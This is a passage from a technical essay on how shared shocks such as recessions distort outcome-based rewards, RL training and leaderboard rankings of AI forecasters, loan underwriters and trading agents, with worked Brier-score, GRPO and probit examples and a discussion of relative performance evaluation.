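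The Cleveland Fed's *Ten Myths about Subprime Mortgages* (2009) explains how rising house prices could hide such a decline. While prices rose, borrowers could refinance even the worst mortgages, so loans that would otherwise have defaulted counted as repaid. An outcome reward based on those repayments would have reinforced the lending that later led to defaults. The paper also argues that falling prices "only revealed" bad loans and did not cause the defaults.

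That last claim is too strong. If a weak borrower defaults in a falling market but could have refinanced in a rising one, the default would not have happened without both the weak loan and the fall in prices. Palmer's finding is compatible with the evidence of declining loan quality, because falling prices do more damage to weaker loans.

This interaction also makes it hard to say what share of a bad record was due to the shock. In the two-underwriter example, the careful book has a default rate of 1% in a calm year and the lax book has 12% in a recession. An analyst can divide the difference of 11 percentage points in two ways:

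| Order of the changes | Due to lax lending | Due to the recession |
|---|---|---|
| Loosen lending first (1% → 2%), then add the recession (2% → 12%) | 1 point | 10 points |
| Add the recession first (1% → 6%), then loosen lending (6% → 12%) | 6 points | 5 points |

Lax lending accounts for 9% of the difference in the first calculation and 55% in the second. Both figures are arithmetically correct, and they differ because lax lending adds one percentage point of defaults in a calm year and six in a recession. An overseer who reads that "most" of a loss came from the economy should therefore ask what the analyst held fixed. The overseer also needs to know how much smaller the loss would have been with better loans in the same recession, which here is six points.

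### A shock the lender should have foreseen

So far, no underwriter could have predicted the shock. The housing crash is a harder case, because a lender might have seen the danger and ignored it. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2008) examines why so many analysts with advanced training, data on past subprime borrowers and modern models failed to anticipate the losses. It attributes the failure mainly to their expectations about house prices. Analysts who had known the path of prices would have predicted a large rise in defaults. Whether the analysts who missed the losses judged well therefore depends mainly on whether the evidence at the time justified treating a fall in prices as unlikely.

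The careful underwriter's book shows why this matters. Its default probability of 2% assumes a 20% chance of recession. Suppose instead that good evidence at the time of approval puts the chance at 60%. The correct default probability is then

0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 6% = 4%.

An underwriter that still reports 2% has made an error, whether or not the recession arrives. If it does, the default rate is again 6%, but the unexpected part of the shock now accounts for only two percentage points of that, instead of four. Approving the loans was also a mistake, because at the lender's margins a loan loses money on average once its default probability exceeds about 2.9%. The careful book crosses that threshold when the chance of recession passes 38%.

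The lax book reaches the same limit when the chance of recession is only 9%. One year in five is a recession year, so its approvals were unreasonable even without any sign of trouble. A lender is at fault for taking on loans that are worthwhile only if crashes are much rarer than they have been in the past, even if it couldn't predict a particular crash. Similarly, subprime lenders could examine the quality of their loans when they made them, even if experts disagreed about house prices. A lender that gave loans to people who could repay only by refinancing was betting on rising prices, and needed a good reason to think the bet was sound.

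The fact that a recession happened also doesn't show that the lender should have foreseen it. Once the recession happens, the careful book has the same 6% default rate whether the chance of a recession was 20% or 60%. To tell the two cases apart, an overseer needs evidence from the time of approval, such as economic forecasts, house price data and the lender's own estimates of its losses in a downturn.

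## What a shared shock does to a training update

A lender that trains an AI underwriter on its own records uses each year's defaults to set the rewards. If all the loans come from one bad year, training pulls the model's forecasts towards that year's default rate. More loans from the same year make this pull more consistent but do not correct it.

### Two forecasts for one loan

Suppose the model gives two forecasts, *p* and *q*, for the same loan, and the reward is the negative Brier score. Let *y* be 1 if the loan defaults and 0 if it repays. The reward for *p* minus the reward for *q* is

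(*q* − *y*)² − (*p* − *y*)² = (*q* − *p*)(*p* + *q* − 2*y*).

GRPO's baseline for two answers is the average of their rewards, so the advantage of *p* is half this difference. Bereket and Leskovec show that with *G* answers the baseline multiplies the expected advantage by (*G* − 1)/*G*, which is a half for two answers and seven eighths for eight. For forecasts of 2% and 4%, the 2% answer's reward is 0.0012 higher than the 4% answer's if the borrower repays and 0.0388 lower if the borrower defaults.

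The baseline removes what the two rewards share, including the effect of the question's difficulty. When a loan defaults, for example, both forecasts incur a loss of more than 0.92, and that shared loss cancels. Turtel and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing answers to the same question in this way reduces the variance from noisy outcomes, and it does for the loans. At a true default probability of 2%, the standard deviation is 0.134 for the reward of a 2% forecast but only 0.0056 for the difference between the two rewards.

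But 0.0056 is still 14 times the average difference, 0.0004, and the outcome alone decides which answer scores better. A repayment reinforces the lower forecast and a default reinforces the higher one, along with the reasoning that led to it. That reasoning may be poor, since *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents predicted the right outcome about as often with reasoning errors as without them.

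Over many loans, the average of *y* is the default rate, *d*, so the average difference in reward is

(*q* − *p*)(*p* + *q* − 2*d*).

If *p* is the lower forecast, this is positive when *d* is below the midpoint between the two forecasts and negative when *d* is above it. Training therefore reinforces whichever forecast is closer to the default rate in the training data. The table applies the formula to the careful book, using default rates from the one-factor model.

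| Training loans come from | Default rate | Average reward of 2% minus that of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| One-in-ten good year | 0.3% | +0.0011 |
| Median year | 1.3% | +0.0007 |
| All years, in proportion | 2.0% | +0.0004 |
| One-in-ten bad year | 4.6% | −0.0006 |
| One-in-twenty bad year | 6.2% | −0.0013 |

In the one-in-twenty bad year, the update points the wrong way and is three times as strong as the average update over the cycle. Larger batches of loans from that year make this error more likely. A single loan reinforces the 4% forecast only if it defaults, which has a 6.2% chance. A batch of 100 loans reinforces it on balance about 87% of the time, and a batch of 1,000 almost always does.

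With enough training on a single year, the model's forecasts would match that year's default rates. After a one-in-ten good year, it would forecast 0.3% for the careful underwriter's borrowers and 0.7% for the lax one's. Both are well below the lender's 2.9% break-even rate, so the model would approve everyone. After the one-in-twenty bad year, it would forecast 6.2% and 11.4% and decline everyone. The right policy is to approve the careful underwriter's borrowers and decline the lax one's. A model trained on either year would rank the two groups correctly but get the level of risk wrong.

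Training on loans from more years reduces the error. The careful book's default rate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points from year to year, so a model trained on ten independent years would typically miss the true average by 0.7 points. Developers can also limit how far one period moves the forecasts by stopping training early or penalizing the model for drifting from its starting point, but the model then learns less from that period.

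### Counting wins instead of weighing them

When outcomes are independent, an update based on average Brier rewards leads to the true probability. Some simpler methods lead to the wrong probability even then, because they record which answer scored higher but not by how much.

Turtel and colleagues describe a method that ranks pairs of answers by how close their forecasts came to the actual outcome, then uses direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer the closer one. If loans default independently with a 2% probability, about 98% are repaid. For those loans, a forecast of 1% is closer to the outcome than the correct 2%, and 0% is closer still. Under the Brier score, a default counts 32 times as much as a repayment when comparing forecasts of 2% and 4%. The ranking counts them equally, so it pushes forecasts towards zero even without a shared shock.

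The method still improved the accuracy of two 14-billion-parameter language models. A model that starts with poor forecasts can improve a lot by moving them to the right side of 50% before the bias towards certainty does much harm.

Filtering has a similar flaw. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) describes earlier work that fine-tuned models on reasoning that had led to better Brier scores than the prediction market's. Suppose a market correctly gives every loan a 2% chance of default, and the model answers 1%, 2%, 3% and 6%. Only the 1% answer beats the market if the loan repays, and only the 3% and 6% answers do if it defaults. The correct answer always ties the market, so it never enters the training set. If two of 100 loans default, the filter keeps 98 answers of 1% and four higher ones, so 96% of the training examples are forecasts that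 are too low.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) found the same problem in reinforcement learning for games and control. It studied policies that imitate whatever past behaviour led to a desired return. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a gamble sometimes gives 1 but loses 2.5 on average. A third of the episodes with a reward of 1 were gambles. A policy that imitates those episodes gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, when it could have got 1 by always taking the safe action. More data does not help, because the policy still imitates none of the gambles that lost.

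The remedy groups episodes so that knowing the group reveals nothing about luck, then labels every episode with its group's average return. A gamble's label therefore reflects its losses as well as its wins. The resulting policy earned the full 1 in the gambling task and also did better at Connect Four and the puzzle game 2048. Averaging works here because luck is independent across episodes. A lender that averaged the profit on the lax underwriter's approvals from one calm year would still get +0.5% and keep approving such loans, because they all shared that year's luck.

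### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standard GRPO also discards the size of a win when it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With two answers, that standard deviation is half the difference between the rewards, so the better answer always gets +1 and the worse one −1, and the update contains no more information than a preference pair.

In a recession year with a default rate of 6.2%, this gives the 2% forecast an average advantage over the group of 0.938 − 0.062, or about +0.88, so the correct forecast still beats 4%. But this does not protect against shared shocks, because the same calculation favours 1% over 2%, and 0% over 1%, in every year when fewer than half of the loans default.

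Ye and colleagues give a formula for large groups and for questions with more than two possible outcomes. Dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as replacing the true probabilities with distorted ones. Each outcome's distorted probability is its true probability divided by the standard deviation of rewards when that outcome occurs, rescaled so that the distorted probabilities sum to 1. If half of a large group answers 2% and half answers 4%, the standard deviation is 0.0194 for a default and 0.0006 for a repayment. The update then pushes forecasts toward a default probability of about 0.06% instead of 2%. In the bad year, it pushes them toward 0.2% instead of 6.2%. They note that the distortion can also flatten forecasts or shift probability between outcomes, depending on the standard deviations.

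The effect is large in practice. Bereket and Leskovec trained a small language model to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly change a pattern of activity in cells. The model's *calibration error*, the average gap between forecast probabilities and how often the events happened, was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. In their simulation, the figures were 0.239 and 0.002. Accuracy barely changed in either case, so an overseer who checked only whether the model picked the more likely outcome would have missed the problem. The bias also reinforces itself, because it grows as the forecasts become more extreme.

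Turtel and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern on questions about real events. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability range, compared with 7.9% without it. Removing the division is clearly right, but it only restores the incentives of the Brier score. Under that score, the best forecast on a training set from one year is that year's default rate.

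### Learning from coin flips

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much irreducible chance interferes with training. The experiment used school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75, and rewarded a small language model in three ways:

- In the regular version, the reward depended on how close the model came to the correct answer.
- In the randomized version, Levy treated the correct answer as a percentage and flipped a weighted coin. A problem with the answer 60 had a 60% chance of the label 100 and a 40% chance of the label 0.
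- In the format-only version, the model earned a reward just for laying out its answer properly.

After 512 problems, the model solved about 75% in the regular version, 65% in the randomized version and 67.5% in the format-only version. The randomized result depended on the coin flips and had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points between runs. So in most runs, the model did worse when it learned from single outcomes than when it received no information about the answers.

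The experiment probably overstates the harm from noise. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regretted keeping the division by the standard deviation and said that keeping it weakened the outcome-based results. When the correct answer is 60, the division pushes the model's answer towards 100, so the experiment mixes bias with noise.

The coin flips were also independent, so an unbiased update would have approached the correct answers given enough problems. To simulate a shared shock, an experimenter could raise every probability in a run by the same ten percentage points before flipping the coins. Training on more problems would then bring the model closer to answers ten points too high.

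Levy also trained models on real questions that had already resolved. The models ended up answering 50% to every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Levy attributed this to the noise in single outcomes.

### What outcome-trained forecasters have achieved

Other developers have had more success with real events. The table shows five training runs on questions with known outcomes, in which developers tried to hide later information from the model. Several draw on Polymarket, a prediction market. The most recent is from *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), which trained an agent to search for its own evidence.

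| Training run | Training questions | Test questions | Before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | 10,000 from Polymarket and 100,000 generated automatically | 1,265 from Polymarket, with later forecast dates | Brier score 0.215 → 0.190 |
| Turtel and colleagues (2026) | 5,120 from July 2024 to January 2025 | 293 from Metaculus, from February 2025 on | Brier score 0.247 → 0.179 |
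| Thinking Machines and Mantic | About 10,000 from August 2024 to December 2025 | Metaculus tournament, second quarter of 2025 | Metaculus score 38.6 → 45.8 (higher is better) |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 events from August 2025 to February 2026 | 230 events from March to May 2026 | Brier score summed over all options 0.731 → 0.626 |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 from Polymarket | 265 from Polymarket that resolved later | Calibration error 0.185 → 0.128 |

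These are substantial gains for small or mid-sized models. The 2025 model from Turtel and colleagues, which combined seven forecasts per question, beat OpenAI's much larger o1 (0.202) but remained well behind Polymarket's prices (0.151). Mantic's model did slightly better than the best general-purpose models. In four of the five runs, the test questions came after the training questions, so the models must have learned something that carried over to later months.

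But each run contains far fewer shared shocks than questions. The 5,120 training questions in *Future-as-Label*, the 2026 paper by Turtel and colleagues, cover seven months and a single US presidential election. Ye and colleagues trained on seven months and tested on the next three, and neither period contained a US presidential election. They asked about most events on several dates, giving 3,965 training tasks. Using several dates instead of one improved the test score from 0.668 to 0.626. The extra dates teach the model to forecast from the evidence available at different stages, but they add no new shocks because all the forecasts for an event share one outcome.

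The mix of topics also matters. Turtel and colleagues' 2025 test set includes questions about the temperature in London and the result of a Southampton football match, which are largely unrelated. In Afifi and colleagues' training set, 40% of the questions concern politics and 34% concern cryptocurrency or finance. One large move in bitcoin's price could settle many of the cryptocurrency and finance questions together.

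Mantic's test has a more specific weakness, because the second quarter of 2025 falls inside the training period. The test questions were new to the model, but the training set included outcomes from the same months and the rest of the year, and some of these may have depended on the same events. For instance, the US announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025, so a model trained on later questions about trade or share prices could have learned something about the tariffs' effects.

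The model could also have learned how often events happened in that period. On Metaculus's scale, answering 50% to every question earns 0 points. Answering 18.8% every time, the share of comparable questions that resolved "yes" in the previous quarter, would have earned 22.3 points in Mantic's test, almost half of the trained model's score. The gain may still be real despite the overlap, since other runs improved on later periods, but it would take a test on later questions to tell how much of the seven points would carry over.

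To find the source of their gain, Ye and colleagues gave the original and trained models the same articles, and the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better. It was still 0.035 better when neither model saw any articles. Training may have made the model less overconfident in general, which would help in any period. It may instead have taught the model what usually happened between August 2025 and February 2026, which would help only while conditions stayed similar. The test cannot separate these explanations because it began the day after the training period ended.

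Afifi and colleagues report that their model beat every leading model they tested, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. A difference of 0.002 on 265 questions is far too small to establish a ranking. Both scores are also worse than the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 50% every time. The team deliberately made the test hard by excluding questions that traders considered nearly settled and hiding the market price from the models. Still, the results are better evidence of improved calibration than of forecasting skill.

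All five tests use events that had already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that most claims of AI systems matching the best human forecasters rest on such backtests, and that live tests with large samples had not reliably reproduced the results. A live test prevents the model from seeing the outcomes in advance, but a single live season still samples the shared events only once.

### When one training question gives away another

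A shared event can also leak information from one training question to the next. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on who won an election and then has to forecast who will win the primaries that preceded it. Knowing the first answer makes the second easy, so the model's rewards rise even though its forecasting hasn't improved.

Sorting the questions by date addresses this problem, because the model then only knows about the past. Paleka and colleagues object that this teaches it to predict only a short way ahead. By the time the model reaches a question from December, it has learned the outcomes from November, so it gets no practice at forecasting December from the start of the year.

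Sorting loans by approval date does not stop the leak. The final outcome of a one-year loan approved in January is not known until the following January. If a developer trains the model on that outcome and then asks about loans approved in April, the model has information that no underwriter had in April. In a recession, the model would learn from the first few thousand loans that defaults are high, and it would earn good rewards on the rest of the year by forecasting 6%. To prevent this, the developer has to withhold each outcome until the model has made every forecast dated before that outcome was known. The model would then forecast the whole first year of loans before receiving any final outcomes.

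Training on the same questions repeatedly makes the problem worse. Turtel and colleagues (2025) showed their model each question only once, in chronological order, and report that repeated passes caused severe overfitting because the model in effect "learns the future".

A randomly chosen validation set will not reveal the error. Suppose a lender trains on most of the loans from the 6.2% year and sets aside the rest to check the model. On the loans set aside, a forecast of 6.2% has an average Brier score of 0.0582, while the correct long-run forecast of 2% has a worse score of 0.0599, so the check favors the wrong forecast. Levy's validation set had a related weakness because it was the last 128 questions in a training run that was not sorted by time. Levy regrets this choice but says that in later experience it has not affected results.

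The lender therefore needs to test on loans from other years. Averaged over the cycle, the 6.2% forecast scores 0.0214 and the 2% forecast scores 0.0196, which correctly ranks the 2% forecast as better. One later year may not be enough, because bad years tend to come in runs. If the next year's default rate is 4.6%, the 6.2% forecast will again score better.

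## How choosing the top scorer favours correlated bets

Outcomes also act as a reward after training, when an overseer compares systems and keeps, deploys or copies the one with the best score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) points out that a proper scoring rule protects against distorted forecasts only if each forecaster's reward rises in step with its score. If only the top scorer wins anything, second place is worth no more than last, so a forecaster can benefit from a more variable score even if its average is worse.

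### A hidden coin

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin. Before any question resolves, someone flips a fair coin. Each question then has a two-thirds chance of resolving "yes" if the coin landed heads, and a one-third chance if it landed tails. The coin is a shared shock, and forecasters who cannot see it should assign every question a probability of 1/2.

The example uses the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so a score closer to zero is better. A gambler who bets on heads by always answering 2/3 has an expected score per question of

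(2/3) ln(2/3) + (1/3) ln(1/3) = −0.64

if the coin did land heads, and −0.87 if it landed tails. The honest forecaster gets ln(1/2), or −0.69, either way.

| Forecaster | Score if heads | Score if tails | Average | Chance of finishing first with unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 | 50% |
| Always answers 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 | 50% |
| Always answers 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0% |

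The honest forecaster has the best average score but rarely finishes first, and adding questions makes a win less likely. With ten questions, the honest forecaster finishes first 14% of the time, because exactly five may resolve "yes". That falls to about 4% with 100 questions and to almost zero with 1,000.

The same thing happens in the careful underwriter's loan portfolio. Suppose a lender compares three forecasters by their average Brier scores (lower is better) on a very large number of loans.

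| Forecast for every loan | Calm year | Recession year | Average over the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0589 | 0.0197 |
| 2% | 0.0100 | 0.0580 | 0.0196 |
| 6% | 0.0124 | 0.0564 | 0.0212 |

The correct forecast, 2%, scores best over the whole cycle but comes second in each year. The forecaster that always assumes a calm year scores highest in four years out of five. It would also give the lax underwriter's borrowers a 2% chance of default, which is below the lender's break-even rate of 2.9%. A lender that used this forecaster would approve these loans and lose money on them over the cycle.

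Even if none of these systems is trying to win, a developer who tests many models with different biases will probably find one whose bias happens to suit the period, and its score will overstate its ability. Paleka and colleagues call this a winner's curse. They think it is unclear whether current language models bet consistently on one version of the future, because their answers to related questions often conflict. But a model trained on a single year's defaults is biased in the same direction on every loan.

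### What contests reward

Some human forecasters make such bets deliberately. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who structured the answers "to maximize my probability of winning" rather than to make each one as accurate as possible. The winner also considered how many competitors had made similar predictions, since a correct answer that everyone shares does not help anyone finish first.

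Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, measured the incentive in simulations. In one, a forecaster who knew the true probability distributions competed against 30 others on five numerical questions. Honest answers put this forecaster in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting the answer to one question raised that to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. These gains are probably a little too high, because each is the best result from a search over many distortions, and each distortion was tested in only 5,000 simulated contests.

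Another simulation had 35 forecasters answer ten yes-or-no questions. The forecasters who reached the top five most often were skilled ones who randomly answered 0% or 100% on the question closest to 50%. Unskilled forecasters came next, followed by skilled ones who exaggerated all their answers. Skilled, honest forecasters reached the top five least often.

The questions in these simulations were independent, so a contest can reward gambling even without a shared shock. Sempere and Lawsen suggest awarding prizes over many more questions so that skill outweighs luck. That works when the questions are independent, but in the hidden coin example, more questions hurt the honest forecaster.

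### When a spectacular success is a bad sign

A recession or a crash also makes some poor forecasters look skilled. In the loan comparison, the forecaster that always says 6% has the best score in a recession year and the worst over the cycle. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them. People who overreact to a few signals predict them more often, so they are overrepresented among those who turn out to be right.

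They found support for this in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s surveys of economic forecasters. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record, missing by 41.5% on average compared with 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, who correctly predicted high inflation when most expected it to be low, was the most accurate in the last period of the data. The same person had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

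These are individual cases, and a bold forecast can also come from better information. But a simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows how misleading it is to judge forecasters only on extreme events. One forecaster makes the best possible forecast, and an "extremist" always adds 2.5 to it. Over all cases, the mean squared error is 0.67 for the best forecast and 6.96 for the extremist. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. An overseer who reviews underwriting systems only after a crash, and promotes whichever one predicted it, makes the same mistake.

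### AI portfolio managers in a rising market

Developers already rank AI investors by their returns over a single period. Qu and Chen (2026), in *CLQT*, tested five language models as portfolio managers from June 2025 to June 2026, while an index fund of large US companies gained 27%. Each model worked either within a structured committee of agents or on its own. Besides returns, the benchmark measured the decision process, including whether trades followed from the stated analysis and whether the system kept to its risk limits.

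DeepSeek's model in the committee version led on the process measures, but its *Sharpe ratio* was 2.99, compared with 3.21 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The Sharpe ratio divides the average return above a safe investment's by the volatility of returns. Qu and Chen also report that the systems with the highest raw returns took the most risk, which a rising market rewards.

The evidence for a conflict between good process and good results is weaker than it first appears. DeepSeek's system also had the highest raw return, 28.6%, so ranking by raw return would have chosen the system with the best process. The difference in Sharpe ratios is also small. Repeated runs of a single configuration had a standard deviation of 0.42, so the two leaders could easily swap places in another set of runs.

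A stripped-down version of one system did about half as much analysis, looked for no new investments and never reviewed its past decisions, yet its Sharpe ratio was statistically indistinguishable from the full system's. Qu and Chen attribute this to a year in which almost any sensible portfolio of shares did well, but the extra analysis may also have been useless. The year had no serious downturn, so the results cannot show which explanation is right.

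Two other studies estimate how much of AI traders' returns came from the market. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) reports 91 runs in total, using six models across three periods of US stock market history. Exposure to the market and to broad investment styles, such as growth shares, accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. No run showed statistically significant skill beyond those exposures.

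*From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tested ten models on Chinese shares and found that nine lost money through their choice of individual shares, after allowing for market and style exposure. Total return was a poor guide to which models chose shares best. GPT-5.5 ranked second on total return but sixth on share selection, while Claude Opus 4.7 ranked fourth on return and first on selection. The bottom four models were the same, in the same order, on both measures.

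### Testing over separate periods

Gambling is less likely to produce the top score if the overseer tests forecasters on several separate periods, each with its own forecast date, as Paleka and colleagues recommend.

The coin example shows how many periods it takes to expose a gambler. Suppose each period has its own coin and unlimited questions, and every gambler guesses each coin at random. To beat the honest forecaster overall, a gambler must guess more than about 75% of the coins correctly. The table shows how often the honest forecaster finishes first.

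| Independent periods | Against one gambler | Against 20 gamblers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Almost never |
| 3 | 88% | 7% |
| 10 | 95% | 32% |
| 20 | 99% | 89% |

Three periods are enough to expose most individual gamblers, but far too few when a developer compares 20 candidates, because at least one of them has probably guessed all three coins correctly. An overseer who tests more systems therefore needs more periods.

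Wang's results show how much rankings can change between periods. The table gives each model's average return, with its rank in brackets, from runs with company names and dates hidden.

| Model | 2026 rally | 2022 bear market | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% (1) | +0.4% (2) | +25.4% (1) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% (2) | −3.7% (4) | +0.9% (6) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% (3) | −5.3% (5) | +16.9% (2) |
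| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% (4) | −8.4% (6) | +13.7% (3) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% (5) | +1.4% (1) | +7.4% (5) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% (6) | −1.6% (3) | +10.6% (4) |

Claude Haiku 5.5 came first in the falling market of 2022 mainly because its portfolio barely moved with the market, which also reduced its returns in the other two periods. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was near the top in all three periods, which is more impressive than one good year, but it had only one run in each. Two runs of the same model in the same period differed by 5.2 percentage points on average, so even this record could be luck. Results from the older periods are also less reliable because all six models finished training after 2022, and their training data may have included what happened.

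### Adjusting for risk

Risk-adjusted scores remove the advantage a lender can gain by borrowing to make larger bets. Suppose the careful underwriter's lender borrows enough to double its lending. Ignoring the cost of borrowing, its profit on its own money rises from 1.0% to 2.0% in a calm year, and its loss in a recession doubles from 1.6% to 3.2%. Borrowing therefore helps the lender in a ranking by raw profit four years out of five, but it leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged because average profit and volatility both double.

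But the Sharpe ratio reflects only the volatility that occurred during the test. In a calm year, a large lax book earns a steady 0.5% and appears to have almost no risk, because the data don't include the 4.7% loss it would make in a recession. The highest Sharpe ratio in Qu and Chen's results, an implausible 9.82, came from a system that completed only five of its 26 rounds.

Even a full year of results gives only a rough estimate of a system's performance. Across the 26 leaderboard entries Wang examined, the typical 95% interval for a run's Sharpe ratio was 3.9 units wide, nearly twice the gap between the best and worst of Qu and Chen's systems that completed the year. Comparing systems over the same days removes some of this uncertainty, but it doesn't show how they would perform in a recession if the year had none.

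Forecast scores have the same limitation. An overseer could penalize forecasters whose scores swing widely from one period to the next, which would count against the gamblers in the coin example, but measuring those swings requires scores from more than one period.

### Rewards that do not depend on rank

Paying every forecaster in proportion to a proper score removes the incentive to gamble. If there is only one prize, Sempere and Lawsen propose a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. If the three forecasters in the coin example receive tickets in proportion to 1 plus their average score, the honest forecaster wins 38% of the time and each gambler 31%.

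The small difference between those figures is a weakness because, as Sempere and Lawsen warn, contestants have little reason to work hard if good forecasts earn only a few extra tickets. Giving the best scores nearly all the tickets would bring back the incentive to gamble. A lottery is also an awkward way to choose which system to deploy, because here it would pick a gambler 62% of the time.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* offers a method that gives forecasters an incentive to report honestly and is almost certain to select the best forecaster when there are enough events. But it requires that learning about one event would not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. Loans exposed to the same recession don't meet this condition, because many early defaults are a good reason to expect more.

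An overseer can sometimes avoid picking a winner by averaging the systems' forecasts. In the coin example, the two gamblers' errors cancel, so the average is 1/2, which is correct. But if most of the systems learned from the same calm years, they will err in the same direction, and the average will underestimate the risk too.

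## Comparing judges who faced the same shock

Other judges' results from the same period are evidence of how hard the period was. In *relative performance evaluation*, an overseer scores each judge against others who faced the same cases or conditions, which cancels out anything that affected them all equally.

A lender can compare both underwriters' default rates for the same year. In the one-factor model, the lax underwriter has the higher rate in every kind of year when both have made many loans. With 1,000 loans each, the lax underwriter has the lower rate by chance less than 1% of the time in a median year. When the two records came from different years, the lax underwriter had the lower rate 29% of the time, regardless of how many loans each had made.

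### Why a peer's result is informative

The economist Bengt Holmström worked out when such comparisons are worth making. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied contracts for an agent whose actions the employer cannot observe, so that pay has to depend on results that also reflect luck. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), he explained the argument roughly as follows:

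1. The agent chooses high or low effort, and the employer sees only a result, *x*.
2. Tying pay to *x* motivates the agent but also exposes the agent to luck. Agents dislike risk, so the employer has to pay more to compensate.
3. The best contract therefore pays a bonus when *x* is likelier under high effort than under low effort, and imposes a penalty when it is less likely. The ratio of the two likelihoods is the *likelihood ratio*.
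4. A further signal, *y*, improves the contract if and only if it changes the likelihood ratio. In other words, it must carry information about the agent's effort that *x* does not.

Step 4 is the *informativeness principle*. A signal can meet this condition by providing information about the luck behind *x*, even if it has no direct connection with the agent's effort. This is why a peer's result is useful even though the agent can't control it.

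Suppose a large loan book has a default rate of 2.9%, and the overseer doesn't know whether the underwriter is careful or lax. Under the one-factor model, a lax underwriter is only about 1.4 times as likely as a careful one to have that rate, because a careful underwriter's book reaches it in a moderately bad year. Then the overseer learns that another underwriter, known to be careful, had a rate of 1.3% in the same year. This means the year was a median one. Any careful underwriter would have had a rate of about 1.3%, so the underwriter with the 2.9% rate must be lax.

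In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Holmström extended the theory to several agents who face shared uncertainty. He concluded that comparing agents is valuable only for the information it provides, and that competition has no value in itself. If the shock adds the same amount to every result, or multiplies every result by the same factor, the group's average contains all the available information about the shock. Each agent's pay then needs to depend only on the agent's own result and that average.

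The theory is about people who must be paid to bear risk, and an AI underwriter does not need such payment. The statistical part still applies, because an overseer assessing the quality of a judgment has the same reason to use any evidence about the shock.

### Choosing a scale for the comparison

Subtracting one default rate from another removes the effect of the shock only if the shock adds the same number of percentage points to both, which rarely happens. The table compares the two underwriters in three kinds of year.

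| Kind of year | Careful | Lax | Gap in percentage points | Lax rate ÷ careful rate | Gap on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-ten good year | 0.28% | 0.74% | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.33 |
| Median year | 1.30% | 2.88% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.33 |
| One-in-twenty bad year | 6.22% | 11.36% | 5.1 | 1.8 | 0.33 |

The *probit scale* replaces a default rate *D* with Φ⁻¹(*D*), the point on the standard normal distribution with that share of the distribution below it. In the one-factor model,

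Φ⁻¹(*D*) = (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √*a*·*z*)/√(1 − *a*).

The state of the economy, *z*, has the same effect on both books, so it disappears when the overseer subtracts one from the other:

(Φ⁻¹(0.04) − Φ⁻¹(0.02))/√0.85 = (−1.751 + 2.054)/0.922 = 0.33.

If the lender knows that the careful book's long-run default probability is 2%, it can therefore work out from a single year, good or bad, that the lax book's is 4%. If it knows neither probability, it learns which book is riskier but not whether either book's default probability is below the break-even rate of 2.9%.

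The right scale depends on how the shock changes the rates. In the simpler example with only calm and recession years, the lax rate is always twice the careful one, but the probit gap between them varies. S&P's default records fit the probit scale better. Across the seven years shown earlier, the gap between companies rated B and those rated CCC or below ranged from 10 to 44 percentage points and the ratio from 4 to 61, while the probit gap ranged only from 1.1 to 1.8.

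The underwriters are also easier to tell apart in bad years. With 1,000 loans in each book, the gap between their default rates is about 1.4 standard errors in the good year, 2.5 in the median year and 4.1 in the bad year.

### What forecasting benchmarks subtract

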